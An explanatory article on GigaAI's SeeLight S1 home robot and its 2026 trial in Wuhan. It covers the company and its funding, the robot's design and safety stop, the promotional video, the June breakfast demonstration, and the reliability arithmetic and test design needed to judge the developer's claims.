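# The SeeLight S1 home robot trial in Wuhan, 2026

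## The event, the developer and the terms needed to follow it

The SeeLight S1 is a household robot with two arms and a wheeled base. The Chinese company GigaAI launched it on 20 May 2026 in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China, and Chinese media presented it as the country's first general-purpose humanoid robot for the home. On 5 June reporters visited a model apartment of about 150 square metres in Optics Valley, the common name of Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone, and asked the robot for bread and chicken wings, which reached the table in under eight minutes. National coverage began on 7 June, when the China News Service, a state news agency, published a report on the visit, *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026). The same evening the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du,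 2026), which added an interview with one of the developers.

The number 100 refers to two different things in this story. 武 wrote that a first batch of 100 robots was already in a residential community for large-scale testing (the community test). GigaAI also announced 100 free places for Wuhan families with old people, children or pets, with applications to open in the third quarter of 2026 (the family trial). China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (8 June 2026) covered only the family trial and described it as still to come.

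### GigaAI and its people

GigaAI (in Chinese 极佳视界) started in 2023. It mainly develops world models, neural networks that predict what will happen next in a scene, and applies them to robots and driving. The S1 was its first product for the home, according to a company release of 15 June, AI云资讯's *极佳视界再获10亿B2轮融资持续领跑世界模型驱动的物理AGI* (2026). 周 (2026) listed the company's other products in *极佳视界或赴港IPO，冲“世界模型第一股”*: a second family of robots called Maker, several devices for recording training data, and two series of models, GigaBrain and GigaWorld. 周 also named the carmaker FAW, the retailer JD.com and the postal courier EMS as customers.

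Sources use different names for the developer and the robot. Several companies call themselves GigaAI, according to Stuff's *Chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026), and in June the website of the Beijing one listed only a very similar-looking robot, the Maker H01. China Daily attributed the S1 to "Hubei Giga World Robot Co", which is GigaAI's company in Wuhan. *Wuhan debuts Shiguang S1 home humanoid robot* (ypyl, 2026), a small news digest, used "Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics", which romanizes the Chinese name. SeeLight is a brand. Its Chinese form, 拾光 (*shiguang*), means roughly "picking up light" and sounds the same as the word for time. In a promotional text from August, 今日热点网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), the company explained the pun as a wish to give families back the time that housework takes.

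Huang Guan is the founder and chief executive of GigaAI, according to 周 and the company's June release. He worked at Microsoft's and Samsung's research institutes in China and led visual perception at Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips and software for cars. Zhu Zheng, the developer whom the Global Times interviewed, is a co-founder and the chief scientist of GigaAI, but chief executive only of its SeeLight brand. Shen and Du gave his full title, which also appears in the August text, where SeeLight is a "sub-brand". Reports that call Zhu the chief executive of GigaAI omit the end of that title.

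Ye Yun, a partner in the Wuhan company and its vice-president for research and development, and Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, also speak for the robot. 武 called Zhu the robot's head of research and development, so it is not quite clear how Zhu's job differs from Ye's. Most of the statements about what the S1 can do come from the developer, through Zhu, Ye and Shang.

The GigaAI funding rounds that 周 listed begin with seed funding on the order of ten million yuan in 2023, followed by nearly 50 million in September 2024, some tens of millions in February 2025 and several hundred million that August. In 2026 the company raised nearly 1 billion yuan in March, nearly 1.5 billion in April at a valuation above 10 billion, and another 1 billion in June. 智东西's *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026) put the total for the three 2026 rounds at 3.5 billion yuan, a little over 500 million US dollars,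 which is several times what the company had raised before.

GigaAI announced the June funding round on the 15th, ten days after the reporters' visit, and 第一财经's *极佳视界获10亿元B2轮融资* (2026) reported it the same day. In the release, the company cited the strong public response to the S1 and promised to spend part of the money on bringing robots into homes. This is ordinary for a start-up, but it means that investors as well as families were reading the company's statements about the S1 in May and June.

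Huang told Bloomberg in July that a new funding round would value GigaAI at 3 billion dollars and that the company would be the first world-model start-up anywhere to go public (凤凰网科技, *世界模型开发商极佳视界最快今年上市，IPO前估值30亿美元*, 2026). A day later, GigaAI said that reports of a Hong Kong listing in 2026 were a misreading of its founder's words (东方财富网, *极佳视界回应IPO传闻*, 2026). Eight weeks later, on 16 September, 可 (2026) reported in *极佳视界完成股改并计划冲刺港股IPO*, for National Business Daily, that GigaAI had become a joint-stock company, with Beijing in its registered name, and planned to file for a listing in Hong Kong.

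### Why Wuhan

Provincial policy is probably a good part of the reason a Beijing company launched its household robot in Wuhan. Hubei has issued a plan for what it calls a breakthrough in the humanoid robot industry, according to a report citing the Hubei Humanoid Robot Industry Alliance. The province has set up a 10 billion yuan (about 1.5 billion dollars) parent fund, which invests through other funds, and wants 85 percent of core components to come from local suppliers. More than 30 companies along the supply chain are already in Optics Valley.

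The 85 percent figure is a target, but it may not be far off. In February 2025 the zone presented ten humanoids that its universities and companies had built with its funding. China Daily's *OVC's humanoid robots debut* (2025) reports that one of them, Tianwen No 1 from Wuhan University, already had 80 percent of its core components from Hubei. That is only one university robot, but the zone also has a factory. *光谷造！人形机器人产业迈入量产时代* (陈, 倪 and 彭, 2026) describes a visit to the province's first assembly line for complete humanoids, which produced 300 of them in 2025. The uses listed for the first of these were as guides in government offices and shops and as inspectors in industry, and did not include work in homes.

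Two local bodies have been linked to the S1 project. One is the alliance just mentioned, which ypyl named as GigaAI's partner in developing the robot. That is thin evidence for a partnership, since Shen and Du credited GigaAI alone. The other is the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which opened in Optics Valley in June 2025. By June 2026 it housed 15 robot companies and was in talks with 40 more, according to 人民日报海外版's *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (2026). Its head of operations, Huang Quanzhou, commented on the family trial for China Daily. Huang knows the field well and is worth hearing, but the provincial leadership created the centre to promote Hubei's humanoid industry.

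### What the words mean

A *humanoid* is a robot built roughly like a person. The industry now also uses the word for machines that are human-like only from the waist up, such as the S1, which is as tall as an adult and has two arms, grippers for hands and wheels instead of feet. GigaAI's June release uses the more exact term "wheel-arm" robot. Wheels make it much easier to keep a tall robot upright, but they can't climb stairs. GigaAI also makes a walking humanoid, the Maker L01. 香港商報's *極佳視界發布通用雙足人形機器人Maker L01 曾獲華為哈勃投資* (2026) reported its launch in August.

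*General-purpose* means that one machine, with one set of software, can do many different jobs, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner does one. For now the word describes an aim. In June the S1 could complete seven subtasks on its own, by 武's count, and the team was teaching it to feed goldfish and arrange flowers. *2026家庭通用机器人第一梯队观察* (今日热点网, 2026), an article that promotes rival makers, contains a fair objection to the way the whole industry talks. A robot that can grasp a cup, fold a shirt and open a drawer has learned several actions, but it is not yet general. If told to tidy the living room, it would have to work out which things are out of place, where they belong and what to pick up first.

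*Embodied AI* is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "heat the chicken wings", and outputs movements, including how far to turn each joint and when to close the gripper. After each short movement, the model uses new images to compute the next one. Zhu described the S1's software to the Global Times as a loop "from perception, to understanding, and to action", which fits this pattern.

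A *world model* predicts how a scene will change. Given a picture of a gripper pushing a cup on a table, for example, it predicts where the cup will go. Developers can use these predictions to generate practice scenes that were never filmed, which is cheaper than having real robots repeat a task, or to let a robot compare the likely results of several movements before it makes one. GigaAI sorts its training data into five layers, with internet video at the bottom, world model output in the middle and recordings from real robots at the top. The predictions can be wrong, and a robot that practises on wrong predictions will learn from those errors.

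*Generalisation* is success with homes, objects or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that has practised for weeks with one microwave in one kitchen may heat food there without a mistake but still fail next door, where the microwave has a dial instead of buttons and stands above the fridge. Generalisation matters more for a product sold to the public, because it must work in homes it was not trained in. Ye told China Daily that the S1 adapts to the layouts of different homes and adjusts when someone moves the furniture. Only tests in homes new to the robot can support this claim of generalisation.

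*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person. The Innovation Center uses it to collect training data. Its third floor has 3,100 square metres of life-size mock shops, restaurants, workshops and homes, where more than a hundred humanoids were in training when 人民日报海外版 visited. In the mock supermarket, a trainer stood behind a robot and used a handset to make it take an item from the shelf and lower it into a basket. Cameras on the robot's wrists recorded what the hand touched, and the system stored the path of every joint. Two other trainers wore virtual-reality headsets and slowly acted out cleaning and shelf-stacking while motion capture turned their movements into data. Staff then discarded the useless recordings and labelled the rest for training. The floor produces 24,000 usable pieces of data a day.

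Teleoperation has a second use: completing tasks the robot cannot manage alone. To an observer, both uses look the same as a robot working by itself. A film of a robot folding a towel therefore proves little about the robot's own ability until one knows whether someone was controlling it.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

Factories suit robots because engineers can arrange the place around the machine. They fix the position of each part, keep the light constant, put up a fence and have the robot repeat one motion all day. Families won't arrange their kitchens this way. Huang Quanzhou told China Daily that industrial work follows fixed sequences, while homes have varied layouts, fragmented tasks and many sources of interference. Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, an American company with humanoids in warehouses and factories, made the same comparison in July, according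 to 今日热点网. A warehouse has fixed aisles and standard racks, while a home has pets, children, visitors and objects left on the floor. Even roads are easier than homes in one respect, because they have traffic rules.

The length of household chores makes this worse. 武 reported that heating food takes the S1 more than ten steps, including grasping, opening and closing doors and keeping time, and that each step needed more than a thousand rounds of training. If a chore has ten steps, any single failure spoils the result and the steps fail independently, then a robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the chore about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). At 95 percent per step, the figure drops to about 60 percent. Engineers can make each step more reliable on a production line by removing variation, but conditions in a home keep changing from day to day.

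This arithmetic applies less to a robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again. Ye claims the S1 can do this, saying it keeps working until the task is finished even when people deliberately disrupt it. But retrying takes time, and some failures allow no second attempt, such as dropping a glass or, far worse, swinging an arm into a toddler.

In *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？*, published in Science and Technology Daily in July, 房, 龙 and colleagues (2026) asked why Chinese humanoid robots that have appeared at the Spring Festival gala and run in marathons are still hard to bring into homes. Zhu said in the Global Times interview that dancing and somersaults rely on the robot's "cerebellum", which handles balance and coordination and which developers can train in simulation by trial and error with fairly mature methods. Housework depends on the "brain", because the robot has to understand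 a room it does not control and plan its work there. The comparison favours a company that sells the brain and puts its household robot on wheels, but the distinction is sound, because a dance routine stays the same from one performance to the next.

Zhu also concludes from it that if laboratories are too orderly to teach a robot about homes, an unfinished robot has to go into homes to learn. GigaAI has staked the S1 on that conclusion. In August the company also agreed to try out robots in a setting between the two, the furnished model rooms of the furniture mall chain Red Star Macalline, where they would at first greet and guide customers.

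## The SeeLight S1 and its launch on 20 May 2026

GigaAI presented the S1 in Optics Valley on 20 May with a film and a live robot. Chen and Liu's *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (2026), a reprint of the China Daily article, includes a photograph of the robot hanging out clothes at the event. The company said that day that the S1 could fold clothes, cook meals, clear the dining table and chat with elderly people, according to ProPakistani's *China Launches Its First General Purpose Household Robot Shiguang S1* (2026). That article mistakenly names the developer as GigaBrain, which is one of GigaAI's series of models.

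The launch reports also leave some doubt about who built the robot. eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026) says that GigaAI, the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and the provincial industry alliance developed it together, while tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots* says that the three unveiled it together. Both summarise the same article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, so they do not settle whether the center and the alliance helped to build it.

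### The machine part by part

Most of the known specifications come from 武's report. The S1 is 1.67 metres tall, has a rounded body and takes up less than one square metre of floor. Two hours of charging gives eight hours of use, though these figures presumably came from the company rather than from 武's own observation. 武 found that the robot moved steadily and almost silently.

The robot's height suits counters, sinks and washing machines, which manufacturers build for adults, but works less well for the top shelf of a kitchen cupboard. GigaAI has promised to improve the robot's reach.

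The S1's wheeled base keeps it upright even with the motors off, but it cannot climb stairs. High door sills, shower kerbs and the edges of thick rugs may also stop it, though the launch coverage does not give the highest step it can cross. This matters little in a single-floor flat, but in a two-storey house the robot would be limited to one floor.

"Less than one square metre" is too vague for a buyer to judge whether the S1 would fit in their home. A square base just under that size would be almost a metre wide, which is wider than many interior doors. The S1's base is probably much smaller, but a buyer with a narrow corridor would want the width in centimetres. UBTECH, another Chinese robot maker, gives this kind of detail for its wheeled humanoid, the Cruzr S2, which it says can turn in a passage 0.8 metres wide, handle 15 kilograms and work at any height from the floor to 1.8 metres.

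No comparable figures for the S1 seem to be public. When Stuff looked for them in June, even the company's listing for the similar-looking Maker H01 gave no weight or strength. Without a lifting limit or a lowest working height, it is unclear whether the S1 could carry a full laundry basket or pick a sock up off the floor. Sparse data are common in this business. heise online's *Chinese robot Astribot S1 performs household tasks* made the same complaint about another Chinese household robot named S1, which its maker also introduced with videos.

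The grippers close on an object from the sides, like tongs. They can hold a door handle, a plate, a slice of bread or the corner of a towel, and the software has far fewer joints to control than it would with a five-fingered hand. One gripper can also hold a shirt still while the other folds the sleeve. But a simple gripper can't roll an object between its fingertips, so to turn a spoon round, the robot has to put it down and pick it up again, or pass it to the other gripper. It probably can't manage buttons, knots or garlic skins. Tools let it do more, and the company's footage shows it chopping vegetables, presumably with a knife in its grip.

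### How the robot learns a home

According to 武, when the S1 first enters a home, it scans the rooms by itself, builds a three-dimensional map and identifies where the furniture stands. If the family later changes the layout, 武 says, someone tells the robot to "relearn the environment", and it updates the map in a few minutes without a visit from an engineer.

Mobile robots usually make such maps by measuring the distance to surrounding surfaces from many positions. Software fits the overlapping measurements together, which also gives the robot's own position. A recognition step then labels objects such as tables and beds, so that the robot can match an instruction like "put it on the table" to a place on the map. The launch coverage does not name the S1's sensors, so it is unclear how closely the S1 follows this pattern.

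Ye Yun went further, telling China Daily that the S1 adjusts to moved furniture in real time, without mentioning a command or a wait. Both accounts can be true if the robot uses a stored map to get from room to room and its cameras to avoid a chair left in the way. But it would hardly need a spoken command for relearning if it always noticed large changes by itself.

The June visit did little to test either account, because the robots had already trained in that apartment and the reporters did not see one start in an unfamiliar home. A map also covers only part of what the robot has to learn. It can show where the microwave is, but not which way the door opens or how hard to pull. Shen and Du put the on-site training for the chores in the model apartment at just under a month, compared with a few minutes for updating the map. The training time matters more to a family waiting for the robot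 to make its first breakfast.

A labelled map of someone's home also raises privacy concerns. Liu Shaoshan, who directs the embodied AI centre at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, advised in 人民日报海外版 in November that home robots should do as much visual processing as possible on the machine and collect only what a task requires. The launch coverage does not make clear whether the S1 stores its maps on board.

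### The stop for children and animals

Zhu Zheng said that the S1 has a "compliant control mechanism" that makes it freeze around children and pets. Zhu spoke to Changjiang Daily, a Wuhan newspaper. The South China Morning Post cited that article, and other English-language outlets summarised the Post. Their summaries differ on what makes the robot freeze. eWeek wrote that it freezes when it "comes into contact with" a child or pet, and tech360.tv that it does so "upon encountering" one. News Times' *Meet China's new humanoid robot* says it stops when they "come too close".

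The difference matters a great deal to a parent, because a robot that stops on contact has already hit the child, and the harm depends on the arm's speed and weight. To stop at a distance, the robot must first detect the child or pet, including a toddler crawling up behind the base or a cat asleep under the table. eWeek's version is probably the closest to what the S1 does, because "compliant control" in robotics normally means that the joints give way when they meet resistance, which is a response to touch. The S1 may also have a camera-based stop, but the term alone is no evidence of one.

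Freezing is also not always safe. An empty arm moving near a toddler should stop, but stopping is less clearly right when the arm is holding a pan of hot oil, or when the gripper has closed on a finger and ought to let go. The stop is also hard to reconcile with Ye's claim that the robot keeps working when people deliberately disrupt it. To do both, the S1 has to distinguish an adult who moves its cup from a child who reaches for it, and in a home with small children it may spend much of the day standing still.

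Nobody seems to have published a test of the stop. 武 did not describe seeing it work in the model apartment, and News Times expected the stop's reliability in busy households to be one of the most closely watched parts of the trials. In November 人民日报海外版 still called safety a hard threshold for home robots in general, because old people, children and pets can enter the robot's working area at any moment.

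A simple test would send a child-sized dummy towards a working robot from every side and count how often the robot fails to stop. If a child comes near the robot 30 times a day, a stop that fails once in a thousand approaches will fail about once a month. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a thousand, testers would need roughly 3,000 approaches in a row without a failure.

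### The promotional video

A promotional video that follows the S1 through a day gives the fullest picture of what GigaAI wants the robot to do. China Daily reports that in the video the robot makes the bed, warms bread in the microwave, cooks stir-fried tomatoes and eggs, pours milk and puts the food on the dining table. After the people leave for work, it loads the washing machine, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet and sanitises its grippers with wet wipes. It then hangs out the laundry, folds it when it is dry, straightens the sofa and the tea table, and finally feeds the fish and waters the plants. The May footage that eWeek described overlaps with this but also shows the robot chopping vegetables and opening curtains.

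The wet wipes are sensible, because the same grippers handle the toilet brush and the bread. But a film can't show whether a wipe gets a gripper clean enough to handle food.

If the footage in the company's edited film is genuine, the S1's arms can reach low enough to clean a toilet, and its grippers can hold wet cloth and tip a carton without dropping it. The film would then show that the hardware is physically capable of these jobs, which is useful to know because the S1 has so few published specifications.

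The film can't show how often the robot succeeds, because the editor chooses the takes. If the robot managed a chore only one time in five, a crew that filmed ten attempts would still have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one good take (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Cuts also hide the time between chores, any help from people and any change of robot or apartment, and the chores may not have been filmed in the order shown, from breakfast to fish. The footage also wouldn't reveal whether the robot was teleoperated. A single uncut take at normal speed, with a clock in view and a count of the failed attempts, would be much better evidence, and the company could produce it cheaply.

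One reason for caution about the video is that it shows the S1 feeding the fish, while according to Shang Dengke the team was still teaching it to do so in June. Both can be true, since a robot that is still learning may well get a chore right once for the camera. If so, the video includes at least one chore that the S1 could not yet do reliably, and it doesn't show how many others are like it. 武 also counted only seven subtasks in June, well short of the number of chores in the video.

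Live demonstrations show failures that editing removes. 人民日报海外版 reported from an exhibition in Wuzhen in November that a China Mobile robot dog could not demonstrate its object-finding function because of the crowd, and that another robot responded late or not at all. China Daily described the film as promotional, and it is best taken as a list of chores GigaAI wants the robot to do. The robot has since done some of them in front of reporters.

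### The SeeLight S2

Less than three weeks after the S1 was first shown, GigaAI was describing its successor. 武 did not name the product but reported that the planned improvements included a base 60 percent smaller, 70 percent more battery life, and a 40 percent wider operating range, with work up to a height of 2.2 metres. Shen and Du listed the same changes without the numbers, along with better algorithms, as features of a SeeLight S2 due in the third quarter of 2026.

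The smaller base addresses the S1's trouble with tight spaces. 武 mentioned narrow corridors and small flats, and Zhu told the Global Times about compact kitchens and bathrooms. The bulky robot was shown in a spacious model apartment of 150 square metres. The 60 percent reduction in 武's report is in the base's volume, so its width would shrink by less. The base would be about 26 percent narrower if every dimension shrank in proportion, or about 37 percent narrower if its height stayed the same.

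The battery change would extend the robot's running time from eight hours to 13.6. Eight hours covers a working day, but the robot would need to charge partway through to work from breakfast to the evening washing-up. With 13.6 hours, it could work through most of a family's waking day.

The wider range is meant to address the S1's limited reach, as the team wants the robot to fetch things from high places and wipe windows. It is unclear what the 40 percent measures. If it refers to height, the S1 now works up to about 1.57 metres, which is below the top of its own head and too low for many wall cupboards. If it refers to the volume the arms can cover, arms only 12 percent longer might be enough.

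These aims conflict. A smaller base has less room for batteries, and a robot lifting a heavy dish at 2.2 metres tips over more easily on a narrow base. The engineers may have good solutions, such as denser batteries or a limit on the weight the robot lifts overhead. UBTECH states a maximum working height of 1.8 metres for the Cruzr S2, so 2.2 metres would be ambitious. The announced changes do not include new hands or a way to climb stairs, and the reports of the S2 do not mention the safety stop.

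GigaAI does not seem to have released the S2 by early December 2026, although 智东西 reported in mid-June that it would launch in the third quarter, together with advance orders for a "founder edition" meant for real homes. The brand's promotional text of 25 August, published by 今日热点网, mentioned only the S1, and no report of an S2 launch has surfaced since. GigaAI may have released the S2 quietly, but a delay is much more likely, because the company has promptly announced its funding rounds, orders and other robots.

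## The breakfast and laundry demonstration of 5 June 2026

In the model apartment, 武 asked an S1 to fetch some bread, then heat chicken wings in the microwave. The food was on the table less than eight minutes later. This is the best public evidence of what the S1 can do, because a journalist, not GigaAI's staff, gave the order. The robot followed a visitor's spoken instructions, found its way around a furnished flat and finished the job.

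### What happened in the apartment

Shen and Du described a larger demonstration, with two S1s working at the same time. One fetched the food, heated the wings, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. Shen and Du credited the China News Service's website for this, and Zhu Zheng supplied their photograph, so they probably did not see the robots themselves. 武, who was in the room for the breakfast, wrote an article for the same agency that mentions only one robot and no laundry, at least as Science and Technology Daily reprinted it. The agency may well have published a longer version, and the second robot probably did what Shen and Du describe. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* also describes both robots, but it draws on the Global Times and China Daily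 and so adds no eyewitness account.

The two accounts also differ on the order given to the robot, which in Shen and Du's version was "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast." That looks harder to carry out, since 武 named both foods and the appliance, while a robot asked for breakfast has to choose a menu. But it could be easier if the developers have tied the phrase to one practised routine. The food and the time are the same in both versions, so one of them may be a paraphrase. If the robot instead made breakfast twice that day, GigaAI has slightly better evidence than it has been credited with.

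The eight minutes run from the order to the food reaching the table. If the microwave ran for two of them, the robot spent up to six minutes on work that would take a person one or two. That's slow, but a family could live with it because they can get dressed while they wait. Nobody seems to have published a time for clearing the table, loading the dishwasher or doing the laundry. The laundry time matters because Shen and Du also mention complaints about how slowly home robots fold. The number and kind of clothes are unreported too, and four towels are a much easier load than a drum full of shirts and socks.

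The demonstration used two robots, which made the chores look quicker than they would be with one. A single S1 would have to do the two chores in turn, and it would need to get the chicken fat off its grippers before touching the clean shirts.

### Twelve steps to a plate of chicken wings

GigaAI does not seem to have published the full list of the ten or more steps that 武 reported for heating food. The table reconstructs what a robot with two grippers would have to do, in twelve steps, with a likely failure for each.

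| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the counter | The base stops a few centimetres off, and every later reach starts from the wrong place |
| 2. Find the plate of wings | The robot picks out a similar dish, or a carton hides the plate |
| 3. Grasp the plate | The gripper tilts it and the wings slide off |
| 4. Open the microwave door | The gripper slips off the handle, or the door opens with a button the robot does not know |
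| 5. Put the plate inside | The rim catches on the frame |
| 6. Close the door | The door looks shut but has not latched |
| 7. Set the time and start | The gripper presses the wrong button, or two at once |
| 8. Wait | The robot comes back too early, or does not notice that the microwave never started |
| 9. Open the door again | The door swings back against the arm |
| 10. Take out the hot plate | The plate has turned, or steam blurs the camera image |
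| 11. Carry it to the table | The plate tips when the base brakes, or a chair blocks the way |
| 12. Set it down | The gripper lets go too early or too near the edge |

Some of these failures are obvious immediately. If the gripper misses the handle, the next camera image shows that the door is still shut, and the robot can try again. An unlatched door is harder to detect. The microwave won't start, but a robot that relies on its own clock will wait two minutes, open the door and serve cold chicken unless it checks for the microwave's light, display or hum. Wings that are hot outside and cold in the middle are harder still to detect, and 武 did not report how hot the wings in the demonstration were.

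The robot can fail at laundry in other ways. A plate keeps its shape when a gripper lifts it, but a shirt hangs differently every time, so the robot has to find the shoulders in a crumpled heap. It can leave a sock in the drum, lift two garments that static has stuck together, or fold a sleeve that is still inside out. Success is also harder to judge than when the robot brings the wings to the table, because a shirt can be folded more or less well. Someone has to decide how bad a fold must be to count as a failure.

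### The seven subtasks and the training behind them

武 said the S1 could do seven subtasks independently, and the article names four of them: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning the table. The other three are probably in Shen and Du's account, where the robots' work can be divided into seven parts. The first robot fetched food, heated it, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher, and the second emptied the dryer, folded the clothes and put them away. If these are the same seven subtasks, "washing dishes" means loading a dishwasher, and the demonstration covered everything the S1 could do alone at the time, which amounted to two household chores, breakfast and laundry.

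It is unclear what counted as a round in the figure of more than a thousand rounds of training for each step. A round could be an attempt by a real robot, a movement that a person recorded by teleoperation, or an attempt in simulation. The Chinese phrase for the number means a thousand or so, or upwards of a thousand, but People's Daily Online's Japanese edition translates it as "several thousand".

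Shen and Du's other figure is less than a month of training on site. They took it from the news agency's report, and eWeek attributed it to the company, presumably the original source. The two figures are consistent for one chore. Ten steps at a thousand rounds each make 10,000 rounds, or about 360 a day for four weeks, which one robot could do in six hours a day if each round took a minute. Seven subtasks of the same length would need 70,000 rounds, or more than 40 hours of robot time a day. GigaAI could have managed this with five or six robots in the flat. More likely, much of the training took place elsewhere or in simulation, and the month on site adapted the robots to this apartment.

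Recording training data on real robots is slow. The Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which uses this method, had more than 30 trainers when 朱 (2025) reported on it for Hubei Daily. One of them, Qu Qiongbin, a graduate born in 2003, started with picking things up and putting them down, and later carefully steered a robot as it sprayed disinfectant on café tables and wiped them. The report was not about the S1, and GigaAI may train its robots differently, but it gives an idea of what a thousand rounds can involve.

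A thousand rounds per step also measures effort and doesn't show how well the robot performs the step afterwards. A family would care more about how much of that effort GigaAI would have to repeat in their kitchen. If each new home needed a month with one training team, a hundred homes would keep that team busy for more than eight years. The business depends on cutting the month to a few days or less, which should be possible if most of what the robots learned in the model apartment also works in other homes.

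Shang Dengke told 武 that the team was teaching the robot to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and tidy toys. It would later learn to read picture books aloud, keep people company and clean up after pets, in line with the "family partner" character the company has chosen for the S1. To feed goldfish, the robot has to shake out a small amount of food and then stop, since overfeeding can kill the fish. Flower stems bruise easily in a gripper. Tidying toys is probably the best test of generalisation of the three, because families own different toys and keep them in different places. In June, 人民日报海外版 photographed robots learning to arrange flowers and tidy a living room at the Innovation Center, so other teams in Optics Valley seem to be working on similar problems.

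### How small errors add up

Nobody outside the company knows how often the S1 succeeds at each step, so these figures are only an illustration. Under the same assumptions as the earlier ten-step example, a robot that gets each of the table's twelve steps right 99 percent of the time would serve the wings about 89 percent of the time (0.99¹²). At 95 percent per step, it would do so about 54 percent of the time.

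If the robot made breakfast every day, an 89 percent success rate would mean a failure about every nine days, and a 54 percent rate would mean one almost every other day.

If a day's housework consists of seven such tasks of twelve steps each, the robot has to complete 84 steps in a row. At 99 percent reliability per step, it would complete them all on about 43 percent of days (0.99⁸⁴), and at 95 percent, on about one day in 74. To finish all seven tasks nine days out of ten, it could fail only about once in 800 steps. A robot can therefore look nearly finished in a demonstration and still be years from being useful, because the last percentage point of reliability at each step matters more than any chores the developer might add.

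Retries improve these figures a great deal. If each attempt at a step works 95 percent of the time, and the robot notices every failure and retries once, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time. The whole task then succeeds about 97 percent of the time, up from 54 percent without retries. If the robot notices only half of its failures, the task succeeds about 73 percent of the time. Noticing mistakes may therefore matter as much as avoiding them, which makes Ye Yun's claim that the S1 carries on after a disturbance more interesting than it first sounds.

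Real failures also tend to occur together. If the base stops in the wrong place, the robot fails at the grasp, the door and the buttons. For the same average reliability per step, the robot therefore has more perfect runs than it would if steps failed independently, but also some runs in which almost everything goes wrong.

### What one good breakfast proves

The breakfast that 武 saw is consistent with almost any of these success rates. A robot that got each step right only 95 percent of the time would still have served the wings without error in more than half of such visits. Even a robot that completed the whole task only one time in twenty could have succeeded that day by luck. If the robot made a single attempt, its success makes only rates below about 5 percent unlikely.

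The robot probably made few mistakes during the run, which took eight minutes, including some time waiting for the microwave. That was long enough for a second try at a door handle but not for a long series of failures. But 武 gave no success rate or number of attempts, so it is unknown whether the robot had failed earlier that morning, before the press arrived.

The setting also favoured the robot, because the visit tested the S1 in the home where it was most likely to succeed. It had practised these chores in this apartment, presumably with this microwave, and the bread and chicken wings were probably where it had learned to find them. A request for something the team had not prepared, such as a boiled egg or the blue cup from the back of the cupboard, would have been a better test than a second plate of wings. Rehearsing is not dishonest, and few companies would choose to show the press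 a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

It is also unclear whether a person helped the robot. 武's article lists working independently among the S1's abilities but does not describe a check for an operator. A visitor would notice someone with a handset in the kitchen but not someone controlling the robot from a screen in another room. There is no sign that GigaAI used teleoperation that day, and a month of practice on site would be odd if a person was going to steer the robot. Still, it would have helped to know who else was in the flat and what they touched, which the article does not report.

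Speaking for GigaAI, Zhu told the Global Times that the S1 "is not completing pre-written scripts", and Ye told China Daily that it does not rely on preset routes. Both claims are probably true in a narrow sense. The exact movements for folding a shirt can't be scripted in advance, because the shirt lands differently every time. If the microwave had a turntable, the plate had probably also moved by the time the robot came back for it. But a robot that works without a script may still fail in a kitchen where it has not practised.

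Ye's claim about disturbances is easier to check. A reporter could have tested it by moving the plate while the arm was reaching for it, but neither 武 nor Shen and Du described anyone trying. Ye did not say what kinds of disruption the company had used. A nudged cup is much easier for a robot to deal with than wings being taken out of the microwave while it waits. If the wings are missing, a robot that "keeps working until tasks are finished" has to search the kitchen, ask where they went, or accept that they are gone.

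### What a fair test would record

The testers would fix the number of attempts beforehand and publish every one. Thirty breakfasts would be a good start. A robot that succeeds 89 percent of the time would manage about 27, and one that succeeds 54 percent of the time would manage about 16, a big enough gap to tell them apart. At eight minutes each, thirty breakfasts would take four hours, plus the time to lay out the food again, so GigaAI could run this test in a day.

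The record of each attempt should include the time, the step at which anything went wrong, whether the robot detected it, and anything the robot broke or spilled. It should also include every human action, from taking over the controls to pushing a plate back within reach, because otherwise a robot that needed help ten times would score the same as one that needed none.

The choice of home matters more than any of this. Testing Zhu and Ye's claims would require repeating the same thirty breakfasts in several flats that the S1 had never entered, using the families' own microwaves and recording any preparation time. In half of the attempts, someone would interfere in a prearranged way, such as moving the plate, shutting the door or leaving a chair in the robot's path. If the success rate fell only slightly, the company's description of its robot would be justified. A fall from 90 percent to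 30 would mean that the S1 had mostly learned one apartment. Repeating the test in the same flats three months later would show whether the robot gets smarter with use, as Ye says.

The American start-up Sunday has published part of such a record for its household robot Memo. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported on 4 December that Sunday had put Memo into 20 homes it had never been in, without extra training for any of them. Over several weeks, Memo folded laundry 121 times and handled 1,860 garments, about 15 a session. It worked without teleoperation for 99.8 percent of the task time, and the hardware did not break down.

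These are Sunday's own figures for a single chore, in homes that the company picked from a waiting list of people who wanted the robot. A percentage of time can also make human help seem rarer than it was. If each session lasted an hour, which is only a guess, the remaining 0.2 percent would total about 15 minutes. The average intervention took just under three minutes, so there would have been five or more in 121 sessions, or about one in every 24 sessions. That is still impressive, though it sounds less perfect than 99.8 percent. The figures that 周 reported also don't include how many garments Memo folded badly. But they do cover unfamiliar homes, the number of sessions and the amount of human help, and nobody has reported any of these for the S1's breakfast.

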